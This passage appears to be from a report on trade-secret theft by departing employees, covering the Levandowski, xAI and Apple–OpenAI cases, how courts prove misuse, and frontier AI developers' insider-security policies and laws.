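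Alsup had also asked federal prosecutors to investigate. In August 2019 a grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, one for each of 26 SVN files and seven Google Drive files. In March 2020 he agreed to plead guilty to the last count, which concerned "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015", a 61-page spreadsheet of the project's goals and technical problems its engineers had solved. Prosecutors dropped the other counts. He admitted taking the spreadsheet with the intent to benefit himself and Uber, and that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty To Theft*).

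Prosecutors asked for 27 months in prison, while Levandowski's lawyers proposed a year of home confinement. Fortune's *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (2020) reports that Levandowski urged the judge to reject the "sinister narrative" that he had stolen secrets worth billions to enrich himself and Uber. In August, Judge Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. SiliconANGLE (2020) reports that Alsup called the theft the "biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" and said that a sentence without prison would give other brilliant engineers a green light to do the same.

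Levandowski never served his sentence. The court postponed its start until the risks from COVID-19 had subsided (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Levandowski's pardon did not affect the arbitration, which concerned his recruitment of colleagues and other breaches of his employment contracts. Google won $179 million, and Levandowski filed for bankruptcy. Uber had agreed to cover the costs of legal action by Google but was trying to get out of the agreement, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Google Engineer Levandowski to Plead Guilty to Theft*. The award was about 200 times the combined fine and restitution from his theft conviction.

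### What the controls would have done

**Notice-period limits** did not apply because Levandowski gave no notice. Requiring notice would have helped only a little. If he had given two weeks' notice before leaving on January 27, he would have resigned on January 13, two days after his last known download. With thirty days' notice, he would have resigned on December 28. Escorting him out that day would have prevented the January downloads, including the one file in his guilty plea, but the 14,000 SVN files had already been on his own laptop for two weeks by then.

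**Revoking access** on Levandowski's last day could not have prevented the downloads that prosecutors describe, because the last one took place 16 days earlier. It also could not have stopped him from opening the spreadsheet, which he last did on February 24, 28 days after he resigned, because he used a copy on his personal MacBook that he could open without a Google account.

Collecting his work laptop would not have helped for the same reason, and he had already wiped it. Google needed the MacBook, which it did not own. It could have asked him to bring in his personal devices so that an examiner could remove Google's files, as Apple later did with Xiaolang Zhang, but Levandowski could have refused.

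A technical limit on personal devices might have worked better. Levandowski said he routinely opened Google documents on his own laptop and that colleagues often shared work files through Dropbox. This account was self-serving, but it is consistent with other evidence. He had synchronised his work email with the MacBook in 2014, and about 50,000 messages were still there in 2016. If Google had allowed downloads from its Drive only to computers it managed, he could not have saved the spreadsheet directly to his own. To stop him from taking the SVN files, Google would also have needed to block external storage, because he first downloaded those files to a work laptop.

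**An exit review** was the most promising of the three. A review going back 60 days would have covered activity from November 28, including the intranet searches, the SVN download, the storage device and the wiped laptop. It would have missed a few Google Drive files from October and November. A review going back 30 days, to December 28, would have found only the January documents. In CERT's studies he would count as someone who stole within 30 days of leaving, although he took more than 99% of the files earlier than that.

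Google had logs of the download, since Brown found it in them about ten months later. The logs survived the wiping of the laptop, presumably because Google kept them elsewhere. However, Google seems to have had nobody assigned to read them when a senior engineer resigned. It regularly audited who had access to SVN, but those audits didn't check what people downloaded.

A reviewer would also have had to recognise the download as theft. SVN is designed to copy whole folders to a user's computer, so a new engineer might download thousands of files on their first day. Uber's lawyers later pointed to an email in which the engineer who ran the server called its contents fairly low-value. A reviewer who saw only the number of files might have accepted that Levandowski, as head of the LiDAR team, was entitled to download them.

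But the full sequence was much harder to explain. A manager who had never used the server copied the whole repository, connected a storage device three days later, wiped his laptop four days after that, never returned to the server, and resigned without notice. Most of the records of these events were in different systems, and someone had to combine them. Google could have been alerted 40 days before he left by a system that flagged a new SVN user's first large download when a new operating system was installed on the user's laptop within a week.

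Even a review in the week after Levandowski's resignation would have come before the Uber deal. Uber signed the term sheet 26 days after he left and the binding agreement 75 days after. In that time, Google could have demanded the files back, told him to preserve his devices, and asked a court for an order under California's trade-secret law, since the federal law did not exist until May 2016. Google would have had less evidence than Waymo had in 2017, and no sign that anyone was using the files, but taking them was itself grounds for a claim. Google might also have been able to contest his last multimillion-dollar bonus payment, which, according to Waymo's complaint, he received shortly before Uber announced the purchase in August.

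Waymo kept its legal protection even though it had not reviewed Levandowski's departure. Judge Alsup found strong evidence that the company had made reasonable efforts to keep the files secret, and Uber did not dispute it. The password, encryption and restricted user list on SVN were apparently enough to meet that standard.

### What Google already knew

Google had unusually good reasons to watch Levandowski, who had run outside businesses for years. In 2011 it bought one of them, 510 Systems, which built equipment for self-driving cars and mapping. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its 2019 indictment that in 2012 he helped form another company, Odin Wave, without telling Google. Odin Wave developed a LiDAR sensor for mapping and changed its name to Tyto. By 2015 it was trying to sell its technology to self-driving car companies, including Uber, and Otto later bought the company.

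Google said in its arbitration claim that a supplier had warned it in 2013 that Odin Wave was ordering a part much like one of Google's own. When Google asked Levandowski, he denied owning any of Odin Wave.

A more direct warning came in August 2015, when Chris Urmson, who then led the car project, emailed Google's personnel department that two people had told him Levandowski was assembling a group of colleagues to sell to Uber. Urmson wanted him fired. The email, which became public during the lawsuit, shows that a senior manager knew of the alleged plan about four months before the SVN download.

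Google kept Levandowski in his job with his access intact. It may have doubted the reports, or feared that firing one of the project's founders would send him straight to Uber. But it could have monitored him more closely without deciding whether to fire him. It would then have had clear reason to ask why he requested SVN credentials in early December, about a week before the download.

Levandowski's colleagues also knew a great deal about his plans. In summer 2015 he told Pierre-Yves Droz, who worked with him on LiDAR, that Uber would be interested in buying the team. On January 5 he told Droz that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's LiDAR technology at his new company. He discussed the start-up individually with more than 20 colleagues, and someone on the team sent calendar invitations for the second large meeting to employees' work addresses. Some of these colleagues were considering job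 offers from him, so they had little reason to report what they knew.

### The Stroz Friedberg investigation

Uber found out about the Google files months before Google did. Before buying Otto, the two companies hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, to examine Levandowski and four colleagues who had also come from Google. Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley (2017), in *Order re: Waymo's Motion to Compel*, explained how the contracts worked:

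1. Each of the five had to answer Stroz's questions and hand over devices and accounts before Uber signed the binding agreement.
2. Once Uber signed, it would cover legal claims by their former employer over earlier "Bad Acts", including theft of trade secrets, even if the sale never closed.
3. This protection did not extend to acts that the person had hidden from Stroz.
4. After signing, Uber could not refuse to close the sale because of earlier bad acts, so it had to make up its mind first.

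The arrangement gave Levandowski a strong reason to confess, because Uber would pay for claims over what he disclosed. It let Uber withdraw from the deal but did not require it to, whatever Stroz found.

Stroz Friedberg's *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016) describes how investigators collected 53 devices and accounts and processed more than 1.5 million files. On Levandowski's MacBook they found folders named "Chauffeur" and "Google", the 50,000 emails, and confidential presentations and diagrams. He had opened some of the Google material after leaving. The investigators found it "difficult to believe" that he had not known how much he had kept.

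He also told them about five disks of source code, laser files and other Google designs, which he said he had found in a closet at home. By his account, he told Uber about the disks at a meeting on about March 11, 2016. One executive told him to preserve them, while Kalanick wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". Levandowski said he then had the disks shredded. Nobody at the shredding company recognised his photograph when investigators visited, but a manager found a March 14 cash receipt for destroying five disks, with an illegible signature.

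Levandowski said he had last used the information on the disks by January 2015. But Stroz found signs that the storage unit holding the disks backed up his MacBook, and that he had connected it as late as March 8, 2016. The disks might therefore have contained copies of the files he took in December, but no one could check this after the disks were destroyed.

In early April, Stroz gave Uber's outside lawyers its partly redacted interview notes, data from the devices, and an oral report on the disks. Uber signed the binding agreement on April 11. The final report is dated August 5, and the sale closed that month. In October 2017, when the report became public, The Wall Street Journal's *Key Filing Made in Fight Between Alphabet, Uber* (2017) concluded that the report showed Uber knew about the files before the purchase, but not that Uber had obtained or used them.

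Uber saw the report as supporting its case. Stroz had found no evidence that Levandowski transferred the data to Otto or anyone else, and Uber said that 60 hours of inspections had turned up no Google material at the company, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber's Internal Investigation Into Allegedly Stolen Trade Secrets Was Just Made Public*. The investigation may also have limited the harm. Prosecutors later argued that the stolen files might have made Levandowski the "savior" of Uber's programme if Stroz had not raised red flags. But Alsup pointed out that Levandowski could consult files on his own devices while working for Uber, and that this would be almost impossible to trace.

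The investigation did not help Google because nobody told Google about it. Uber and Levandowski fought to keep the report confidential, but Corley ordered Uber to produce it in June 2017. Levandowski, but not Uber, then asked a federal appeals court to intervene, which delayed the report's release until that court rejected his arguments, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2018).

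Stroz also lacked Google's logs, which probably led it to misread the most important evidence. It saw that a folder called "chauffeur-svn", with about 24,000 files and subfolders, had been moved to the MacBook's trash on December 14, 2015, and suggested that Levandowski might have been trying in good faith to clear out Google's material before he left. Google's records showed that he had downloaded the files only three days earlier, and prosecutors say he put them on the MacBook the same day he moved the folder to the trash.

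## After departure: courts and the new employer

Google and Waymo took legal action only after Levandowski had taken charge of Uber's self-driving cars. An employer that discovers a theft sooner may get its files back before anyone uses them.

### What each remedy can recover

| Remedy | How soon it can act | What it can recover or prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand letter | Days | Files, if the leaver or the new employer cooperates | Nobody has to obey it |
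| Agreed forensic inspection | Days to weeks | Known copies, and a record of what the person opened | Covers only the devices and accounts that somebody discloses |
| Temporary restraining order | Days after a suit begins | Devices and accounts; a short ban on using the files | Needs good evidence at the outset |
| Preliminary injunction | Often two or three months | A ban on use until trial | Cannot remove what a person remembers |
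| Damages | Years | Money | An individual may be unable to pay |
| Prosecution | Days for a search, often years for a conviction | Seized devices and restitution | Prosecutors decide whether and when to act |

A demand letter is useful even though it has no legal force. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a new employer is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that it was improperly acquiring or using someone else's secret. A letter that names the person and describes the files makes it hard for the new employer to claim ignorance later. Apple wrote to OpenAI about its concerns in February 2026, five months before it sued, according to The Dispute Index. However, a letter may also give a thief time to delete evidence.

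An employer can ask a judge for a temporary restraining order without warning the former employee. If the judge issues the order before hearing the other side, it lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. In extraordinary circumstances, a federal judge can also order officers to seize the material, and must then hold a hearing within seven days. These seizures are rare because the employer has to show that the person would evade an ordinary order.

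Damages come much later. A court can award the owner's actual loss plus any gain to the thief not already counted in that loss, or a reasonable royalty instead. It can add exemplary damages if the theft was wilful and malicious. But the employee may be unable to pay. Levandowski went bankrupt after he was ordered to pay $179 million in arbitration, and most engineers have far less money. A former employer that wants substantial damages therefore usually has to win against the new employer, which is harder than winning against the employee who copied the files.

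### xAI v. Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, obtained a court order against Xuechen Li within six weeks of his alleged copying. According to xAI's complaint, Li copied confidential files on July 25, 2025, resigned three days later to join OpenAI, and admitted at a meeting in mid-August that he had taken them. Li has denied wrongdoing.

*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, and the firm's earlier posts describe what followed. OpenAI says it made Li an offer on July 28, the day he resigned, and that he accepted by August 1. If all the dates are right, he copied the files before he had a formal offer.

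The day before xAI sued in late August, the FBI searched Li and his home, car and hotel room. Agents took three phones, several computers and a flash drive, and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. On September 2, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order requiring Li to hand over his devices and accounts and identify every place where xAI's information might be. It also barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer.

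Federal law limits court orders that keep people out of jobs, but the order against Li was temporary. It depended on his deleting files, not on his forgetting what he knew, though he still lost the job because of it.

The criminal investigation then slowed the civil case. Li's lawyers argued that telling xAI where he had stored its data would help prosecutors convict him, and he invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination. On September 9, the judge ruled that he had to attend a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath, but could refuse to answer individual questions. In a civil case, unlike a criminal one, a court can hold a person's silence against them. The judge also let xAI seek evidence from third parties immediately.

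The judge scheduled a hearing on a longer injunction for December 2, 2025. The suit was still pending in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI acted much faster than Google did in the Waymo case. It confronted Li less than three weeks after he resigned, while Google took about eight months to discover Levandowski's download. Revoking Li's access when he resigned would have been three days too late, but even a review of the previous week's activity would have covered the alleged copying. xAI could not quickly establish whether other copies existed, because Li had allegedly had the files for 39 days by the date of the order.

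### xAI v. OpenAI

In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI. It alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer as part of a plan to obtain its secrets. The amended complaint made specific allegations about three of them, as Beck Reed Riden reports:

- Li allegedly uploaded the entire source code of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to personal iCloud and GitHub accounts.
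- Jimmy Fraiture, another engineer, allegedly used AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-transfer feature, to copy code for running models on large clusters of chips. OpenAI said he had deleted what he downloaded before he joined.
- A senior finance executive allegedly took a confidential plan for expanding xAI's data centres to a similar job at OpenAI.

xAI pointed out that several of these people had spoken to the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded files while negotiating job offers. It also treated a cloud link from the recruiter as a possible route for stolen code. OpenAI produced screenshots indicating that the link led to a packet about employee benefits.

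Judge Lin dismissed xAI's claims against OpenAI on February 24, 2026, but gave xAI until March 17 to file an amended complaint. She found that the complaint described what the employees had done before joining OpenAI, but not what OpenAI had done. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, put them into its systems or made anyone's job depend on handing them over.

California law makes it harder for a company to prove that a former employee used its secrets in a new job. Some states recognise "inevitable disclosure", the theory that a person in a very similar new job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. California courts reject this theory because it would in effect impose a non-compete agreement. Similar jobs and suspicious timing are therefore not enough proof on their own.

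xAI's early success against Li also weakened its case against OpenAI. Because the restraining order kept him from starting work, the judge had no basis to infer that OpenAI had used anything he took. xAI had alleged that Li opened his personal accounts from OpenAI's network, which is hard to reconcile with his never having worked there. Getting the order was still clearly the right choice, since stopping a disclosure is worth more than a better claim for damages after one.

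The next version of the complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted to learn about Grok 4, released that July, because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training that Li understood. On June 15, 2026, the judge dismissed this version too and barred xAI from filing the claims again. According to Claims Journal, she said employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and a contrary ruling could expose them to liability whenever they did. OpenAI called the suit part of a "campaign of harassment" by Musk.

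The decision protects ordinary hiring but leaves former employers with a practical problem. xAI could use its own logs to see what left its network, but most of the evidence of what OpenAI received would be at OpenAI. A plaintiff normally gets access to that evidence only after showing that its claim is plausible.

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple alleges that Chang Liu used one of its circuit schematics at OpenAI and that Tang Tan coached departing employees. These allegations concern conduct at OpenAI, and xAI's complaint included few of that kind. No court has decided whether Apple's allegations are true.

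On August 3, 2026, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI and the two men from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing its trade secrets (Claims Journal, *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case*, 2026). Apple has also alleged that at least 11 other former employees kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*).

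OpenAI denies the allegations and says it neither needs nor wants Apple's secrets. It argues that Apple is trying to discourage employees from joining a competitor and is presenting "ordinary job interviews" as theft. OpenAI and the two men also object that the suit relied on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left Apple.

On October 13, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents early and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. At a hearing the next day, he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's information. But he said that inspecting every device and repository containing Apple's secrets sounded like a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone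 Maker* (2026). Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples" among its 400 former Apple employees, and that Apple would limit the inspections to them.

The judge approved an agreement between the two sides on October 16, so he never had to rule on the injunction. According to the Dispute Index, the defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information and not to destroy relevant evidence. The agreement also gave them 14 days to submit forensic images of devices and accounts containing Apple's information to Apple's expert. The images cover 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

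Apple now says that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using" its information. This is true in that a judge approved OpenAI's agreement not to use it, but he did not find that OpenAI had done so. A company can make such a promise without admitting past use, and OpenAI gives up little by making it if its denial is true.

Later in October, the judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

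On November 27, OpenAI countersued Apple, accusing it of stealing trade secrets by rehiring the former employee who had allegedly sent more than 100 files to personal accounts. *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that OpenAI now suggests he may have joined OpenAI to steal the documents. OpenAI also accused Apple of threatening suppliers that work with both companies. *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's reply that the counterclaims are "a transparent attempt to distract" from Apple's own lawsuit.

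The countersuit also attacks Apple's offboarding. OpenAI says Apple encourages employees to use personal devices and accounts for work, then prevents them from properly separating work data from personal data when they leave. OpenAI calls this a "trap" that lets Apple accuse almost any departing employee of theft. If Apple's practices leave company files in most leavers' personal accounts, finding such files there is weak evidence of theft. But those practices don't explain new downloads made weeks after a person has left. Apple says its case concerns deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident.

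The trial is due to begin on July 19, 2027, almost 18 months after Liu left Apple. Even under the agreed inspection, OpenAI had until October 30, 281 days after he left, to submit the images. By then, an engineer could have made many of the design decisions that a stolen file might influence.

### Proving that someone used a secret

A copied circuit design can leave visible evidence in a product. An engineer can buy the device, open it and compare its circuit board with the original. Two teams might independently choose the same chip for technical reasons, but they are unlikely to make dozens of the same arbitrary choices, such as where to put spare test points. Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), a software case, a court let the claims proceed because the two companies' products allegedly had identical oddities and bugs.

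A stolen training method may be harder to recognise. Suppose an engineer brings a rival a technique that cuts the computing power needed for training by 10%. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the whole field achieves the same reduction about every five weeks, so an outsider could not attribute a slightly better or cheaper model from the rival to one engineer.

Proving that a company used a stolen training method does not require explaining how the finished model works. The company's training code, settings, experiment logs and messages should show which method it used and when it adopted it. The main obstacle is getting access to those records. AI developers' incomplete understanding of their own models therefore matters less than it may seem. Beck Reed Riden argues that this gap makes the problem especially serious, and quotes Sam Altman's admission that OpenAI has not "solved interpretability",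 meaning that it cannot trace a model's answer back to its causes.

Logs may not show every use of a former employer's information. For example, a researcher who remembers that an experiment failed there can avoid repeating it, and that choice leaves no log entry.

Model weights are probably easier to trace than methods. A company that suspects a competitor of serving a copy of its model can send both systems the same unusual prompts and compare the answers, including their errors. The competitor could disguise the copy by training it further or by hiding the detailed probabilities behind each answer. It could also use stolen weights only for internal research, where outsiders can't test them.

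When direct evidence of theft is unavailable, courts can infer it from how quickly a competitor develops its product. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive and its head of hardware of taking its source code to a competitor, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of them left. WeRide's expert testified that AllRide could not have developed the technology independently in that time. AllRide also put its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The expert said that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

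Judge Davila, who is hearing Apple's case, also presided over the WeRide and Autodesk cases. In 2020 he decided the WeRide case against AllRide as a penalty for destroying evidence, including emails. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to preserve its records, whatever they contain.

A rival's rapid development is weaker evidence of theft in AI because companies release new capabilities constantly, many researchers pursue the same ideas at once, and AI coding tools make fast work more plausible than it was in 2019. A developer can prepare better evidence in advance by keeping dated records of its own experiments and putting harmless oddities in its code, such as an unnecessary constant with an unusual value. If the same constant appears in a rival's code, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

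### What a careful new employer does

The February ruling in xAI's case gives new employers a fairly clear idea of what to avoid. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI's claims might have survived with evidence that a recruiter told candidates to bring confidential material, that a job depended on bringing it, or that OpenAI's systems contained it.

Before the interview, a careful employer tells candidates in writing not to disclose confidential information and asks them to confirm that any slides contain only public material. Interviewers can ask how someone would debug a failing training run or what role they played in a published project, but they should not ask which settings a rival uses or what it plans to release. It helps if at least one interviewer does not work on the competing product, because that person has less reason to probe for details.

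These rules leave a grey area, because a good answer to a technical question draws on experience, and even a careful candidate may not know where general skill ends and a former employer's secret begins. A short note of the questions asked would help both sides if a dispute arose later.

The offer letter should repeat that the person must not bring files, devices or account access from the old job. It should also tell them to return everything through the former employer's normal process and not to delete files on their own, because doing so can look like concealment.

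Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee, Eugene Ling, in September 2025. Scale alleged that Ling had taken more than 100 confidential documents and tried to win one of its largest customers for Mercor before he left. Mercor said that it had no interest in Scale's secrets and had never opened the old documents Ling had in a personal Google Drive. It had offered to have him destroy them. Ling said he had not used the files. The offer may well have been sincere, but destroying the files before an examiner had copied them would have made Ling's account harder to check.

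On the first day, the new employer should provide a clean laptop and block personal cloud accounts from synchronising with it. It can check its own systems for files that carry a competitor's name or confidentiality label. If it finds any, an outside examiner should handle them, under written instructions on whom to tell. The employer's engineers should not open the files to see whether they matter, because that could spread any secrets they contain inside the company.

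A check protects the former employer only if somebody acts on the result, and Uber bought Levandowski's company despite what Stroz Friedberg had found.

Keeping new hires off work that overlaps with their old jobs is the strongest precaution and the most disruptive. A company could keep an engineer who designed a rival's training system from working on its own system for six months, but it probably hired the engineer for that expertise. This seems practical only for a few people who knew a specific unreleased project. For instance, someone who worked on a rival's unreleased headset could spend a few months on a different kind of device.

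If liability depends on knowledge, a new employer may prefer not to check whether its hires brought stolen files. The "reason to know" standard limits this tactic, especially after a demand letter, but doesn't eliminate it. The better argument for checking is commercial, since a company that builds a product on stolen files may later have to stop using them, open its systems to a rival's expert, or redesign the product just before launch.

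### Whether the threat of a suit deters

Nobody seems to have measured how many employees leave files behind because they fear a lawsuit. US federal courts receive roughly a thousand trade-secret suits a year, but that number is a poor measure of deterrence. It leaves out the people who were deterred, and it could rise because of more theft, better detection or employers that are quicker to sue.

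The cases suggest that well-known suits and prosecutions alone are not enough to deter theft. Levandowski's prosecution was famous in Silicon Valley, and Ding was indicted in March 2024. Apple sued Di Liu in June 2025 for allegedly taking files to Snap. If the allegations against them are true, Xuechen Li copied xAI's files in July 2025, and Chang Liu began downloading Apple's in February 2026.

The risk of being sued may not worry a departing employee much. Apple has sued two of the more than 400 former employees it says now work at OpenAI, or about 0.5%. Adding the 11 others it suspects brings the share to about 3%. Most of the 400 probably took nothing important, so the risk is higher for someone who did take files, but it may still seem small compared with a valuable job offer.

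Punishments also vary widely. Ding and Xiaolang Zhang each received less than a year in prison, and Levandowski served no time, but Xiaorong You, a chemist convicted of stealing formulas for can coatings and of economic espionage, received 14 years. Research on crime generally finds that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. By that reasoning, an employer would deter more theft by telling staff that it reviews every departure from a sensitive team than by reminding them of the ten-year maximum sentence.

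Companies probably respond to the threat of legal action more than individuals do, because they have more to lose and have lawyers to warn them. OpenAI withdrew Li's offer after the court order, and Uber dismissed Levandowski during Waymo's suit. An engineer who knows they could lose the new job over stolen files has a more immediate reason not to take them than a possible verdict several years away.

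Lawsuits can also discourage honest people from changing jobs. A judge can make an employer pay the defendant's legal fees for bringing a trade-secret claim in bad faith, and OpenAI raised this against xAI. But these awards are rare because most courts require both a baseless claim and an improper motive. An engineer who did nothing wrong may still have to hire a lawyer, surrender personal devices and explain the case to a nervous new employer long before anyone decides whether the suit has merit.

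## What frontier AI developers commit to, and limits that apply before anyone resigns

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, publish a good deal about keeping insiders away from model weights but very little about employees who leave. Most of the controls they describe apply during employment. These controls matter to offboarding because they limit what an employee can copy before deciding to resign.

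### What the developers publish

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it activated a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), meant for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Its report on the change describes some of the more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

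Anthropic designed these controls to stop criminals, corporate spies and "basic insiders", but not "sophisticated insiders". The terms are misleading because they describe a person's access, not their skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. An ordinary research engineer about to join a rival therefore counts as sophisticated if their current job involves handling weights.

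Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its change history (Anthropic, 2026). The wider exclusion that replaced this one still applied in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary, says Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Two-person approval still applies to such insiders, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop them.

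The security section of the May 2025 report never mentions departing employees. In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights in a risk report, and none of them is about leavers either. Three would still help if an employer forgot to revoke something:

- People with privileged cloud access have to sign in again every hour, so a forgotten session should not last long.
- Only approved, company-managed devices can sign in to systems that hold weights. A leaver's personal laptop would fail this test, but an unreturned work laptop would pass until somebody removed it from the list.
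- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

Anthropic almost certainly has an offboarding process. It holds SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, and auditors for both normally check how a company removes leavers' access. It also draws on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which includes the control on departures that lets each organization set its own deadline. But outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic takes to revoke access or how far back it reviews a leaver's activity.

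A company has a fair reason to keep some of this private. Apple alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief gave recruits an internal Apple document describing the checks it runs on departing employees, and a published procedure would be just as useful to a thief. But a developer could publish the longest it took in the past year to revoke a departing employee's access without revealing what its reviewers look for.

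OpenAI publishes less detail. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) reported significant investments in "insider threat safeguards" for its research infrastructure and unreleased weights, but did not describe the safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more specific, listing encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging as protections for unreleased weights. It also states that security covers "network, device, and personnel risks".

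OpenAI (2026) published that framework on May 28. Five days later, according to OpenAI's account in the Apple lawsuit, an employee on his last day sent confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. If so, controls on model weights would not have prevented this, because the files were product images and engineering data.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, sets a higher standard for models with "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI wrote that its approach to these models would have to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", but it had none at the time.

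Other developers also concentrate on weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies and treats the security of model weights as one of the main elements of their policies. Four of them approached it as follows in 2025:

- Google DeepMind matched dangerous capabilities to recommended security levels, using a scale developed by RAND.
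- Microsoft planned to restrict access to the weights of high-risk models mainly to core research, safety and security teams. For models that pose a critical risk, it expected to need physical limits on how fast data can leave.
- Meta planned to limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts.
- xAI aimed for security good enough to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state.

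### Commitments, goals and recommendations

A detailed policy may commit a developer to less than it first appears to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts keeping at least the ASL-3 protections, which include access and security controls, among Anthropic's unilateral commitments.

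The most ambitious statement about insiders is only a recommendation. Anthropic thinks that once AI systems can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require restrictions or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Because the standard is aimed at catastrophic misuse, a company could meet it and still lose its training methods to a competitor.

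Public goals fall between the commitments and the recommendations, and Anthropic says they are not "hard commitments". In the goal most relevant to offboarding, Anthropic (2026) aims, by January 1, 2027, to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders. Central records would make exit reviews much easier because reviewers would not have to piece together evidence from separate systems, as they would have had to in Levandowski's case.

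The main text of the Responsible Scaling Policy mentions former employees only in a promise that non-disparagement clauses won't stop them from publicly raising safety concerns. That protection is important, but it doesn't address theft.

### Outside advice and binding duties

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* has been more influential than most advice. It describes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Level 3 is meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders, and levels 4 and 5 increasingly capable state operations. RAND recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running an insider-threat programme.

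No developer has to follow this advice, but several use it as a standard. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4 once models have either of two dangerous capabilities. A later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich et al., 2026), covers the research ideas that controls on model weights mostly leave exposed.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed a broad legal duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models. The code calls for security designed to resist insiders as well as other threats. It also recommends background checks for people who could reach unreleased weights, and strict limits on who has access. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed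 the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". A departing employee is an internal party, but the law sets no deadline for closing that person's accounts and doesn't require any particular exit review. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to describe how it would comply.

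New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version largely follows the California law but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting critical safety incidents.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer took a complete model to a competitor, and the competitor used it to sell a cheaper chatbot, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground.

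| Rule or advice | Is it binding? | What it asks for on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 study | No | Few copies, few people with access, an insider-threat programme |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Adequate cybersecurity, with no detail on insiders |
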